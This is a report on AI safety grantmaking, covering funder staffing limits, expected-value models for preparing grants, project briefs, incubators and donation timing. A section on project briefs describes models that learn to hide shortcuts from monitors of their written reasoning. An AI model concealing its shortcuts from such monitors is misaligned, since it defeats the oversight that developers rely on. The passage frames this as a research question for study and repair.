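Coefficient's spending then grew much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it was on track to pass the $1 billion planned for the year. Some of these commitments cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

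Larger grants account for much of the change. Coefficient made most of its grants over $20 million for AI safety and biosecurity in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Kairos, which runs programmes to bring people into AI safety, received $50 million for two years. It had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six. Coefficient also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator.

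Alexander was therefore at least partly right, since organisations that Coefficient Giving already knew took much more money within months. Yet Coefficient still names staff time as its main constraint. Both can be true because a $50 million grant to a familiar team doesn't take fifty times as much work as a $1 million grant to strangers. A funder short of staff can spend more by making larger grants, but that does little for small, new projects.

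### An example funder with nine months to prepare

Consider an invented funder, called the example funder from here on. It has three grantmakers and a 70% chance of receiving $60 million in nine months. Many Anthropic employees face a similar wait, as Pollard reports. The funder wants enough approved projects to use the whole sum on the day it arrives. All the inputs below are invented:

- 40 grants of $1.5 million each use up the $60 million;
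- a quarter of approvals go stale before the money arrives, so it needs 40 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 53 approvals;
- one proposal in three wins approval, so it needs about 160 proposals;
- each proposal takes 30 hours to investigate, so the total is 4,800 hours.

Three people who each spend 110 hours a month on grants have 2,970 hours in nine months, or 62% of the hours they need. They could investigate 99 proposals and approve 33, of which about 25 would still be good when the money came. Those 25 projects would account for $37 million of the $60 million. Each project that is ready on the day takes 120 hours of work.

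Some of these inputs can be compared with real figures. Coefficient's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time on things other than grantmaking, such as hiring and advising grantees, which would leave about 110 hours of a full-time month for grantmaking. The approval rate of one in three is more doubtful. It is plausible for proposals that have survived a first reading, but an open call may attract ten or more for each one approved. At ten per approval, spending 30 hours on each proposal would take 16,000 hours in total.

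The table changes one part of the plan at a time.

| Change to the plan | Hours needed | Hours available | Money with projects ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 2,970 | $37 million |
| Two more grantmakers from the first day | 4,800 | 4,950 | $60 million |
| Two more grantmakers for the last five months | 4,800 | 4,070 | $51 million |
| Rejections take 10 hours, approvals still take 30 | 2,667 | 2,970 | $60 million |
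| Half the money goes to six known organisations, $5 million each | 2,640 | 2,970 | $60 million |

The row for known organisations assumes that the funder investigates eight of them for 30 hours each, approves all eight and loses two before the money arrives. This is a small version of Alexander's proposal, and it closes the gap without any hiring. Rejecting weak proposals sooner also closes it. Hiring works too, but only if the new people start early, and recruiting them takes time from the three grantmakers who are already too busy.

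Deciding what the project should be before anyone applies can also save hours. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that grantmakers now have to judge a plan and the person proposing it together, and that they could concentrate on the person if the plan were already agreed.

### When early preparation pays

The hours show what the funder can do, but not whether it should do it, since there is a 30% chance that the money never comes. The case for preparing one project early depends on six quantities, all again invented:

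- p, the chance that the money comes: 0.7;
- s, the chance that the project is still good when it does: 0.75;
- V, the project's value: $1.5 million;
- g, the share of that value lost for each month of delay: 2%;
- d, the months that preparation saves: 6;
- c, the cost of preparation: $30,000.

Preparation helps only if the money comes and the project is still good, which has a probability of p·s, or 0.525. In that case the project starts six months sooner and avoids losing 12% of its value, or $180,000. The expected gain is

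p·s·g·d·V = 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.02 × 6 × $1.5 million = $94,500.

In that same case the funder would have had to pay for the preparation later anyway, so doing it early wastes nothing. It wastes the $30,000 only if the money fails to come or the project goes stale. The expected waste is

(1 − p·s)·c = 0.475 × $30,000 = $14,250.

The gain is more than six times the waste. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the lowest chance of money at which preparation breaks even:

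p = c ÷ (s × (g·d·V + c)) = $30,000 ÷ (0.75 × $210,000) ≈ 0.19.

So on these numbers, the funder should prepare even if it thinks the money probably won't come. This result also holds under large changes in the other inputs. With p at 0.7, preparation still breaks even if delay loses only 0.3% of value a month, or if preparing a project costs nearly $200,000.

The six-month figure is a reasonable guess. If the funder did nothing until the money arrived, it would need only 120 proposals, because no approvals would go stale. Its three grantmakers would take almost 11 months to review them, so the average project would wait about five and a half months. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay urging donors to give before the surge, reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision.

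The monthly loss is much harder to estimate. The same essay calls the cost of waiting extremely high, and Coefficient Giving says money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan, but neither gives a rate.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, but would personally have guessed higher. Even a much higher chance of a crash would leave p, the chance that the money comes, above 0.19, unless donors were also likely to change their minds. But Chen suspects that existing funders' wealth also depends heavily on AI. A crash could therefore also cut the example funder's ordinary income, leaving it unable to pay for the prepared projects from other money.

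The formula also assumes that the money would otherwise sit idle. If a known organisation could use it on the first day, at 95% of the value of the new project, preparation would save only 5% of V instead of 12%. The expected gain would fall to about $39,000 and the break-even chance would rise to 0.38. A funder therefore gains less from preparing new projects to the extent that Alexander is right about what existing organisations can absorb.

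### Hours taken from today's grants

The most serious objection is that the $30,000 may cover the grantmakers' wages but not the value of the other work they would have done, which matters if a funder can't easily hire more of them. Each approval takes 90 hours, because two of every three proposals fail. On Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million a year, a grantmaker working 110 hours a month on grants could move about $2 million in those 90 hours, to recipients who could start now.

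Suppose that preparing one future project delays a grant of $1.5 million, payable today, by m months. At 2% a month, each month of delay costs $30,000, and the funder bears that cost whether or not the new money comes. The break-even chance becomes

p = (c + g·m·V) ÷ (s × (g·d·V + c)).

With a one-month delay, the break-even probability of new money arriving is 0.38, and with two months it is 0.57. With three months it is 0.76, which is above the example funder's 0.7, so preparation is no longer worthwhile. If the grantmaker delays today's grant by six months to avoid the same delay to a future one, the funder ends up worse off even if the new money is certain, because some of the prepared projects will go stale.

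The number of projects to prepare therefore depends on how busy grantmakers are. If they are as overworked as Muehlhauser says, early preparation mostly delays grants that could go out now. If Abramovitch is right and they have time to spare, it costs little more than their wages. A small funder waiting for a large gift may well have grantmakers with time to spare, because it can run out of money for the year before they run out of hours. It can also pay for help that doesn't use their time. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post noted that funders in other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers, although independent experts may be harder to find in AI safety.

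If half of the example funder's hours are free, it has 1,485 hours for preparation. That is enough to investigate about 50 proposals and have 12 projects worth a total of $18 million ready. It could plan to give part of the remaining $42 million to organisations it already knows, and investigate other proposals once the money arrives.

Because the funder can prepare only 12 projects, the order matters. Suppose an urgent project loses 5% of its value each month and has a 50% chance of still being good in nine months. With the other inputs unchanged, preparing it is worth about $138,000 after expected waste. Preparing a slow theoretical project that loses 0.5% a month and has a 90% chance of still being good is worth about $17,000. The funder should prepare the urgent project first, even though it is five times as likely to go stale.

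## Writing project briefs before anyone applies

A project brief is a short written plan for a project that may not yet have a team. Funders already publish long lists of research gaps, but a team can rarely start work from a gap alone. Somebody has to pick one question, decide what to try first and estimate the cost. A funder can do this before anyone applies.

### From a gap to a brief

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text to catch misbehaviour. That works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, lists as a priority the question of when written reasoning is informative enough to rely on. In May 2026 Muehlhauser included better monitoring of written reasoning among dozens of projects that Coefficient wanted somebody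 to start. The problem is well known, but a researcher who wants to work on it still has to decide which model to use, what to measure and when to give up.

The agenda also includes the question of when a model's written reasoning is optimised to look good instead of showing how the model decided. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts during training, and the penalty accidentally covers the model's written reasoning too. The model might learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts instead of taking fewer of them. A developer who discovers the mistake late could go back to an earlier copy of the model and lose the training since then, or continue without the penalty and hope that the model becomes open about its shortcuts again. Two or three people could start work on the narrower question of whether the second option works.

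Here is a brief that the example funder might write. The staffing, costs and thresholds are invented.

| Part of the brief | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | If a penalty on written reasoning has taught a model to hide shortcuts, does further training without the penalty make it mention them again? |
| Why it matters | Developers need to know whether they can repair such a model or must return to an earlier copy |
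| First experiment | Over two months, train three copies of a model with the penalty and three without, on programming tasks where the code alone reveals a shortcut. Compare how many shortcuts each group leaves unmentioned |
| Result that would end the project | The penalised copies hide less than 10 percentage points more of their shortcuts than the others |
| Staff | Two researchers and an engineer for nine months |
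| Compute | $150,000–450,000 |
| Model access | A model that anyone can download and train. A developer's own saved copies would help later |
| Budget range | $600,000–900,000 |
| Possible harms | The method could help someone build models that evade monitoring. Good results on small models could make developers careless |
| Expiry date | Three months after writing, or sooner if someone publishes an answer |

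The first experiment has to measure shortcuts without relying on what the model writes, because that writing may be dishonest. If the copies trained without the penalty hide 10% of their shortcuts, the researchers need about 200 shortcuts from each group to distinguish that rate from 20%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Automated programming tasks can supply that many cheaply. Chance differences between training runs are a bigger worry, so the brief specifies three copies of each kind, and even three may be too few.

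Three people for nine months cost $450,000 at the $200,000 per person per year assumed earlier, and compute makes up the rest of the budget. The first two months would cost $100,000 in staff time and perhaps $50,000 in compute. The funder would learn whether there is any effect to repair after spending a quarter of the budget or less.

A stopping result is easiest to agree on before anyone's salary depends on it. Choosing one also makes the writer consider what the field could learn from a failure. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for proposals lists common reasons for rejection, including vague methods such as "we will explore" and no clear account of what the field would learn if the project failed. In this project, finding no effect would suggest that such a penalty doesn't lead models of this size to hide their shortcuts. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't justify another seven months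 of work.

The entry on harms can be short. Coefficient tells applicants to its governance call to focus on significant risks rather than list every possible one. For this project, the main decision is whether to publish the trained copies, and the funder should settle that with the team before paying.

### A scale of readiness

Funders often call a project "ready" when they mean only that they like it. We devised the five levels below for this report to define readiness more precisely. A project moves up a level when somebody produces the evidence in the last column, regardless of how long the funder has been discussing it.

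| Level | What exists | Evidence needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A named gap | Someone can explain what decision an answer would change |
| Brief | All ten parts of the plan | An independent researcher thinks the first experiment is feasible, and a search finds nobody already doing it |
| Brief with a team | A lead and the core staff | The lead has revised the brief, agreed a start date and confirmed compute and model access |
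| Vetted | Approval to fund the project if money comes | Written checks of merit, people, budget, legal standing and possible harms |
| Ready to pay | A payment the funder could send this week | Agreed terms, an organisation able to receive the money, and confirmation in the past month that the team is still available |

A vetted project can also go back to being a brief if its lead takes another job. The funder will then have to repeat its checks on people, even if it can keep its judgement of the science.

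The 12 projects that the example funder could prepare with half its staff time would need to be at one of the top two levels when the money arrived. They would be better preparation than 50 briefs without teams, because nobody would be available to start those 50 projects.

### How funders scope work now

Most funders publish something between an idea and a brief and leave applicants to finish it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, described 21 research areas with eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each. Schmidt Sciences invites proposals that advance the aims of its agenda, even if they match none of its listed questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published an agenda in May 2025 and opened a fund for outside researchers that July. The Institute for Progress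 (IFP), an American think tank, goes furthest toward a full brief. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) presents 16 written-up projects for philanthropists or governments to take on, and in January 2026 IFP invited pitches for more.

| Call | First step for applicants | Planned timing | Money offered | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, 2025 | 300 words | First reply in two weeks, decision about two months after a full proposal | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | About $40 million planned, but no public tally of awards is apparent |
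| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Full proposal | May deadline, decisions in summer | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | The programme's first round, in 2025, funded 27 projects |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project, 2025 | Expression of interest | 14–16 weeks from launch to decision | £50,000 to £1 million | Over £27 million for more than 60 projects |
| IFP, Launch Sequence, 2026 | 200–400 words | 8–14 weeks from accepted pitch to published plan | $10,000 to the author | One new plan, dated May 2026 |

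Schmidt's first round came from a $10 million programme (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025), which works out at no more than about $370,000 per project. The 2026 call is more ambitious and favours large proposals that study a few questions in depth. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a Schmidt pilot on a narrower topic, with $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models.

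UK AISI has the most systematic way of getting from a large problem to small ones. Its staff start with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and look for the steps that nobody can yet support. Their first example was debate, a method that trains AI systems to argue in a game where honest, accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer relying on it would have to defend four claims:

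- the systems have learned to play the game well;
- the game rewards correct answers;
- the systems will behave similarly once in use;
- being right most of the time is safe enough.

Each unsupported step becomes a problem for specialists. One such problem is finding the situations in which a model would behave badly. Researchers who study the insides of models can work on that without explaining a whole model, while researchers who work on debate can assume for now that someone will solve it. A commenter who doubted that debate would work still thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving. A good test for a brief is whether its problem would be worth solving even if the larger plan failed, since the plan may well fail.

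The institute admitted that many problems on its list were "not concrete enough to work on yet". UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, which sorts the questions by academic discipline, covers some fields in much more detail than others, mainly because staff and their collaborators had worked on them more. The fund dealt with part of this after the first application by giving shortlisted applicants four weeks to develop their proposals with a research sponsor, according to the timetable in the government's listing for *The Alignment Project*. Finishing a plan together with researchers is probably easier for grantmakers than writing a complete one in a field they don't know.

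IFP lets different people propose an idea, write the plan and run the project. Someone who sends only an idea can earn $1,000 if another author turns it into a published plan. IFP also offers to introduce authors to funders and help find a project lead. IFP says one of the first 16 plans inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation, another led to a fund that will buy technical documents from biotechnology companies, and a third became the basis of a draft bill. A fourth plan was about removing a common type of security flaw from open-source code, and its author won grants to explore founding a nonprofit.

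IFP published this list while recruiting new authors, and several of its other examples are people continuing work at organisations such as RAND, who might well have done so anyway. But even four useful results out of 16 would be good value, since the plans cost $160,000 in fees ($10,000 each) plus the staff time to edit them. The speed is less impressive, since only one plan IFP lists, on delivering drugs to particular tissues, is dated after the January call.

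In January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance so that some of its staff could spend less time on open calls and more on finding and filling gaps. Muehlhauser would have preferred to have enough staff for both.

A short-staffed funder should also write briefs selectively. Where capable people already apply, a paragraph on the funder's aims may be enough, because the applicants will write better plans than the funder could. A full brief makes more sense for a gap that remains unfilled after several calls for proposals. The example funder's three grantmakers might write five or six full briefs and fill the rest of their list from applications.

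### How quickly briefs age

In its 2025 technical call, Coefficient Giving wrote that AI agents could match experts on some open-ended tasks that take people a few hours, but failed at many that an expert could finish in a day. About a year after applications closed, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which Muehlhauser described as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system. By then, an experiment designed around the weaknesses of early-2025 models would have needed new tasks and perhaps a new purpose.

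The written-reasoning brief could go out of date just as quickly. Suppose two months after the funder writes the brief, a large AI company answers its question for one model, using far more compute than a small team could buy. The funder could keep most of the plan, including the programming tasks and the staff, and change the question to whether the same repair works on other models.

The example funder assumed earlier that a quarter of its approved projects would go stale in nine months, or about 3% a month. Briefs that depend on the behaviour of the newest models will probably go stale faster. Suppose half of them are out of date after four months. The chance that a brief is still current after t months is then 0.5^(t/4), which is 21% for a brief finished nine months before the money arrives and 71% for one finished two months before.

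This changes when the funder should do the work. IFP allows up to 14 weeks to write a plan, and the example funder would want about two months afterwards to find and vet a team. It should start this brief about five months before it expects the money and use the earlier months for slower-moving projects. Grantmakers should still give urgent projects priority for their time, but do that work closer to when the money arrives. If the funder can afford $150,000 from its ordinary budget, it would be even better to pay for the first experiment now.

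When a brief reaches its expiry date, the funder keeps it, but someone has to reread it, ideally a researcher who follows new results closely. The choice of model, the test tasks and the compute estimate will usually need changing first, so it helps to keep them together on one page. UK AISI treats its own agenda similarly and calls the published version a "snapshot in time".

Funders' plans can change faster than the research. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on 7 February 2026. By 25 February, Coefficient was winding down the fund behind it. Coefficient kept reviewing the applications but expected to pay for fewer projects than it had announced. UK AISI had expected the Alignment Project to reopen in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme that year is unlikely. Researchers who had spent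 weeks on a plan for either funder had reason to feel misled. The example funder has a 30% chance of receiving no money, so it should tell anyone it asks to develop a brief about that risk and pay them for their time.

### Whether funders choose duller projects

Researchers often notice an odd result long before a funder hears of it, while grantmakers tend to write up what they already understand and can defend to a colleague. Coefficient partly acknowledged this in 2025, when it described its list of topics as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It also set a high bar for proposals on entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and for conceptual work on the risks. That is understandable, since those proposals may be the hardest to judge, but it discourages the people most likely to bring the funder ideas it hasn't considered.

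The history of science has at least one strong counterexample. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, describes how Warren Weaver ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division after taking over in 1932. The division had previously let scientists apply in broad areas and funded the best ideas until the money ran out. Weaver instead put about 80% of its budget into a new field, which he named molecular biology. Many of the important experiments failed or barely worked in the first five years, but he persisted for about two decades. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel laureates, 15 of whom had received Rockefeller money, on average about 20 years before their prizes.

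The Nobel count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a foundation that pays for much of a small field will have funded most of its prizewinners, whether or not it chose them well. Weaver is also famous because his bet succeeded, and funders who spent 20 years on a field that came to nothing are rarely written about. Still, he shows that a funder can choose something bolder than its applicants would have proposed.

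But he chose only a field and left the experiments to scientists. A project brief is much narrower, so the risk of dullness is greater. The funder can reduce it by fixing the question and requiring a stopping result, while letting the team replace the first experiment with a better one. This is why the readiness scale requires the lead to revise the brief. If three possible leads all want to change the question, the funder has probably chosen the wrong question.

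### What it costs to redirect researchers

A project brief is useless if nobody wants to carry it out. The best evidence on this comes from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research and sometimes issues calls for work on particular topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. He looked at how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier work and how much money was on offer. He also accounted for how a scientist's decision to apply depends partly on who else is likely to apply.

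Closeness mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1% of matches had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. According to an abstract of Myers's earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. Myers considered that a small change of topic.

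Still, Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, and that this might more than make up for the extra cost.

The fourfold figure probably doesn't carry over to alignment. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and years of new training, while a machine learning researcher can often use the same skills and computers on a different question. Coefficient Giving says it has seen many researchers move into safety work and do well. Also, Myers studied responses to published calls, and a personal approach from a grantmaker may work better. But even if the multiple for alignment were only two, attracting a slightly more distant team to the written-reasoning project would cost an extra $600,000 to $900,000, enough to pay for four to six first experiments.

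It is cheaper to fit the question to the researchers' existing work. UK AISI did this by sorting its problems by discipline, so that a game theorist or a cognitive scientist could find one in familiar terms. It funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who, according to UK AISI, are using ideas about symmetry breaking to make AI training more predictable. For the written-reasoning brief, the researchers whose work is closest already train open models on programming tasks, and the funder should describe the first experiment in terms they use every day. It should also show them a draft before looking for a lead. If none of them would take the project on at the proposed budget, the funder should change the question before offering more money.

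## Finding founders and helping organisations grow

A project brief needs a team before work can start. A funder can recruit a founder, pay for an incubator (a programme that helps people form teams and start organisations), or ask an existing organisation to take the project on. Each of these takes months, which is one reason to begin before the money arrives.

### Recruiting a founder

In active grantmaking, the funder outlines a project and then looks for a founder, who reshapes the plan around their own strengths and views. Muehlhauser says Coefficient has done this several times and thinks it went very well, but he doesn't name any of the resulting organisations. He says this approach takes much more staff time than assessing applications. In late 2025 he was hiring recruiters to help with the searches.

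80,000 Hours reports some individual successes. One grantmaker travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation. Other cases took less persuading. The two researchers who were leaving a large AI company needed only a quick seed grant, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy already had a team for the fellowship that Hazell suggested. These are grantmakers' own accounts, and they show that work started, which is easier to establish than how much good it did.

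As a rough calculation for the example funder, suppose a search takes 100 hours and one in three finds a founder. Finding each founder then takes 300 hours, and vetting the project takes the usual 30. If a quarter of the projects go stale, as before, the funder spends 440 hours for each one that is ready when the money arrives, compared with 120 for a project that came in as an application. With the 1,485 hours it can spare, it could prepare three such projects instead of 12. A project found this way would have to be worth nearly four times as much as an ordinary one to justify the time. An important gap that nobody has applied to fill may be worth that much, but the time required is a reason to run only one or two searches at once.

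On these assumptions, most searches end without a founder. A founder who agrees mainly because the funder asked may be worse than none. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may go to great lengths to please a grantmaker, even when the grantmaker doesn't feel strongly about a suggestion. Some grantmakers avoid this by starting with the person. They read new research, contact people with interesting ideas and ask what they would do with a million dollars. The person wants to do the project they describe, though it may match none of the funder's briefs.

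### Incubators and what became of eleven organisations

Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, planned a three-month first programme. Participants would spend a month online, attending workshops and trying out possible co-founders on joint assignments. They would then spend two months together in London building their organisations, and finish by presenting to donors. Catalyze's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* budgeted $635,000 for 20 people, or about $32,000 each, mostly for housing, stipends and Catalyze's staff. By mid-2024 Catalyze had raised about $130,000 and was planning a modified version.

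Catalyze had hoped to start the programme in early 2024, but it ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Catalyze reports over 200 applicants for the pilot. Participants estimated that the programme had brought their plans forward by 11 months on average, though people who have just founded something can only guess what they would have done without it.

In early 2025 Catalyze introduced the eleven participating organisations and stated how much funding most of them were seeking. Later information exists for five of them.

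| Organisation | Planned work | Money sought | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra Research | AI agents that do safety research | $100,000 | Its founder co-founded Coordinal Research, dormant since spring 2026 |
| An unnamed start-up | The same | $400,000 | Its founder joined Coordinal, then left in October 2025 |
| Luthien | Software to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy | $500,000 | Ended by summer 2026 |
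| Wiser Human | Tests of safeguards on AI agents | $400,000 | Finished a paper in October 2025 and planned more work |
| TamperSec | Boxes that detect tampering with AI hardware | Up to $2 million | Hiring for three posts, in an undated notice |

At most nine of the eleven organisations still operate, and probably no more than eight, since the unnamed start-up seems to have merged into Coordinal. It is unclear whether Netholabs, More Light, Live Theory, Anchor Research, Aintelope and AI Leadership Collective still do. Catalyze had picked out Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal as promising examples, but two of the three stopped within about 18 months of the programme. Catalyze had also hoped that at least 30% of its organisations would each raise over $1 million within a year. Of the three, Luthien raised the most early on, at nearly $190,000.

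Ronak Mehta, who founded Lyra and co-founded Coordinal, has written a frank account of what went wrong. Between January 2025 and January 2026 he parted with three successive co-founders. His early grant applications failed, and then an investor put in $125,000. He writes that more than half of a sum that size goes on compute and contractors, and the rest can't pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Meanwhile, AI companies released tools that did much of what his software did. In April 2026 Coefficient turned down his $1 million budget for the following year, citing too little research experience.

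A grant can have some lasting value even if the organisation it funded closes. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, now runs Separatrix, which studies how people and AI systems might cooperate. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* reports that the project started with about $30,000 left over from Luthien. Dhyani's page on the funding platform Manifund lists about $205,000 in donations to it since then.

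Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that works mainly on global health and animal welfare, has a longer record. *CE incubation programs applications now open* reports that eight of nine participants in one early round started organisations, with grants of $100,000 to $220,000. By July 2026 the incubator had helped launch more than 50 nonprofits, according to Coefficient Giving. These figures count launches and don't measure how the organisations performed. The incubator's staff research ideas before the founders arrive. For the global health track of the September 2026 cohort, Ambitious Impact, which runs the programme, accepted only people without their own charity idea. This is close to what a funder does with project briefs, although a health programme is easier to specify in advance than a research agenda.

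Newer AI incubators have too short a record to show which of their organisations will last. Catalyze planned several programmes a year from 2026. Seldon Lab in San Francisco runs a 12-week course for start-ups, which it says have raised over $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Seldon Lab*. But investors want something that sells. Mehta, who attended another accelerator, 50/50, says the founders in its AI safety group learned that attracting strong investment meant giving up much of their safety aims.

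Austin Chen of Manifund launched Surplus, an incubator for software projects, in 2026. He discussed it with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Habryka has advised about two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field, but he made a tentative exception for Chen. Chen tells newcomers excited by the coming money to start projects, because projects will be scarce.

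The example funder shouldn't try to build an incubator in nine months, given how long Catalyze's first one took. It could pay for places in an existing programme and offer its briefs to the participants.

### Planning grants

A planning grant pays for the finished design, legal entity and first hires that a project needs before it can use full funding. Seed money for new teams is similar. Catalyze's *AI safety seed funding network* presents three to six proposals to donors in each round, and suggests that $50,000 to $300,000 can get an organisation started.

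Mehta's experience suggests that the lower end of that range is too little if the grant also has to pay for the research. He now thinks small grants may do net harm, because they keep a team trying without enough money to succeed. He says he needed at least 6 to 12 months without having to think about fundraising. A funder can reduce this risk by limiting the grant to planning and setting a date for its decision on the rest.

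Suppose the example funder offers a team $100,000 for four months of planning. At $200,000 a year, the lead costs about $67,000, which leaves $33,000 for legal fees, recruitment and a little compute. If the full grant follows, the project starts four months sooner. Using the earlier assumptions (a 70% chance of money, a 75% chance that the project is still good, and 2% of its value lost per month), the expected gain for a project worth V is

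0.7 × 0.75 × 0.02 × 4 × V = 0.042V.

The expected waste is 0.475 × $100,000 = $47,500, so the grant breaks even when V is about $1.13 million. The grant makes sense for a new organisation that needs $3 million, but not for the written-reasoning project, whose budget is at most $900,000. The funder would do better to pay for that project's first experiment. The calculation leaves out what the funder learns about the team. If the co-founders fall out in the third month, it is much better to find out before paying the full grant.

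Founders should choose a legal form early. Mehta and his partner spent months undecided between a nonprofit and a company. In 2026 Luthien was changing from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and Apollo Research announced the same change in January of that year. Donor-advised funds normally pay only charities, so a team that becomes a company may lose access to much of the money that Anthropic's employees have set aside.

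### Why organisations can't simply double

Expanding an organisation that already works avoids most of these problems. The funder and the organisation agree on the extra work and a budget, and the organisation then hires. Funders can commit large sums this way. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But turning the money into good research takes much longer than securing it.

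Catalyze argued in its original proposal that existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to employ the available talent, often because growth is hard and isn't always right for them. As an incubator, Catalyze has an interest in saying so, but arithmetic supports the argument. If one manager can supervise six people well, a team of seven has one manager and six researchers. If the team doubles to 14, it needs a director and two managers, and the new managers will probably be two of its best researchers. That leaves 11 researchers, seven of them new. Further growth eventually adds another layer of managers. To explain why funders don't just enlarge existing organisations, *Founder Toolkit*, a list of resources for people starting AI safety organisations, cites an essay on the harm that such layers tend to do.

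Hiring also takes up the same senior people's time. If each of the seven hires takes 80 hours of interviews, test tasks and reference calls (an assumed figure), and three senior staff split the work evenly, each spends about 187 hours on it. That is more than a month of full-time work, not counting training.

More money doesn't always bring more compute immediately, either. Mehta had free credits from Amazon's cloud service, but limits on his account stopped him from using them for his main experiments. He rented processors elsewhere and spent about $30,000 in a month. Teams that study unreleased models, or a developer's saved copies of a model, also need the developer's permission, which a funder can't buy for them.

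Some organisations grow very fast. If Kairos doubles its staff twice within a year, as it planned, and nobody leaves, three quarters of them will have been there for less than a year. That is probably manageable for training programmes that repeat each season, but riskier for a research group where each newcomer needs long supervision.

A funder can often see trouble before an organisation's results suffer. Research leads may spend most of the week interviewing, or new staff may have no regular supervisor. Deadlines may slip while headcount rises, and people hired in the past year may start to leave. Rented processors may sit idle because nobody has had time to set up the experiments. The accounts may also show commitments to salaries and leases that the organisation has not secured the money to cover. A healthy team may show one or two of these signs in a busy quarter. When several appear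 together, the funder should offer to pay for a manager or an operations lead before it pays for more researchers.

Another option is to turn part of an organisation into a new one. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which was already supporting local AI safety groups, hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn that work into an independent project, then looked for a co-founder. The project became Kairos. Charity Entrepreneurship prefers separate charities to one large one because small organisations move faster and can take a wider range of risks, and because founders work harder on something they own. But every new organisation needs its own accounts, board and fundraising. Mehta ended up doing three jobs at once, and now wonders whether he should have had an organisation at all.

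Experienced teams can also combine. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the research start-up Timaeus had formed a nonprofit called Sequent. It starts with people who know the field, which no incubator can offer. But they were already working on alignment, so at first the field gains only what they can do better together.

### Giving before the surge

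Organisations grow slowly, so when a donor gives can matter as well as how much. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, made this argument in December 2025. He usually gives away half his income and was considering giving from his savings as well, because he expected Anthropic's employees to have billions to donate soon.

Kaufman imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now, so that the charity has $1.2 million and then $10 million, or split it evenly, so that the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 this year increases this year's money by 9%, while giving it next year increases next year's by only 1%. He knew from his own project that programmes take time to scale, and he thought early money would go furthest where it prepared an organisation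 to use later money well.

He conceded that Anthropic could fail or take years to list, and that its staff might want to fund other things. Commenters added that young, unprofitable companies often collapse, and that many people who become rich keep what they once meant to give away. One said that in the employees' position he would spread his gifts over several years, because US tax law limits how much a donor can deduct each year. The median forecast on a prediction market at the time was June 2027, but the listing happened seven months earlier.

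This uncertainty reduces the advantage of giving now. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to a charity whenever its budget doubles. If the $10 million is certain, a dollar next year is worth a tenth of a dollar now. If there is only a 70% chance of it, and otherwise the charity gets $1 million again, next year's dollar is worth 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37 of today's. Even at a 20% chance, it is worth 0.82 of today's, so giving now is still better.

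That changes if the charity's other income would also fall. Suppose its budget drops to $500,000 if the new money doesn't come, perhaps because its existing donors' wealth depends on AI too. A dollar next year would then be worth twice as much as one today. At a 70% chance of the surge, giving now is still better, since the later dollar is worth $0.67 today on average. At a 20% chance, it is worth $1.62, and the donor should wait. Kaufman's argument therefore depends on both the chance of a surge and what happens to the charity without one.

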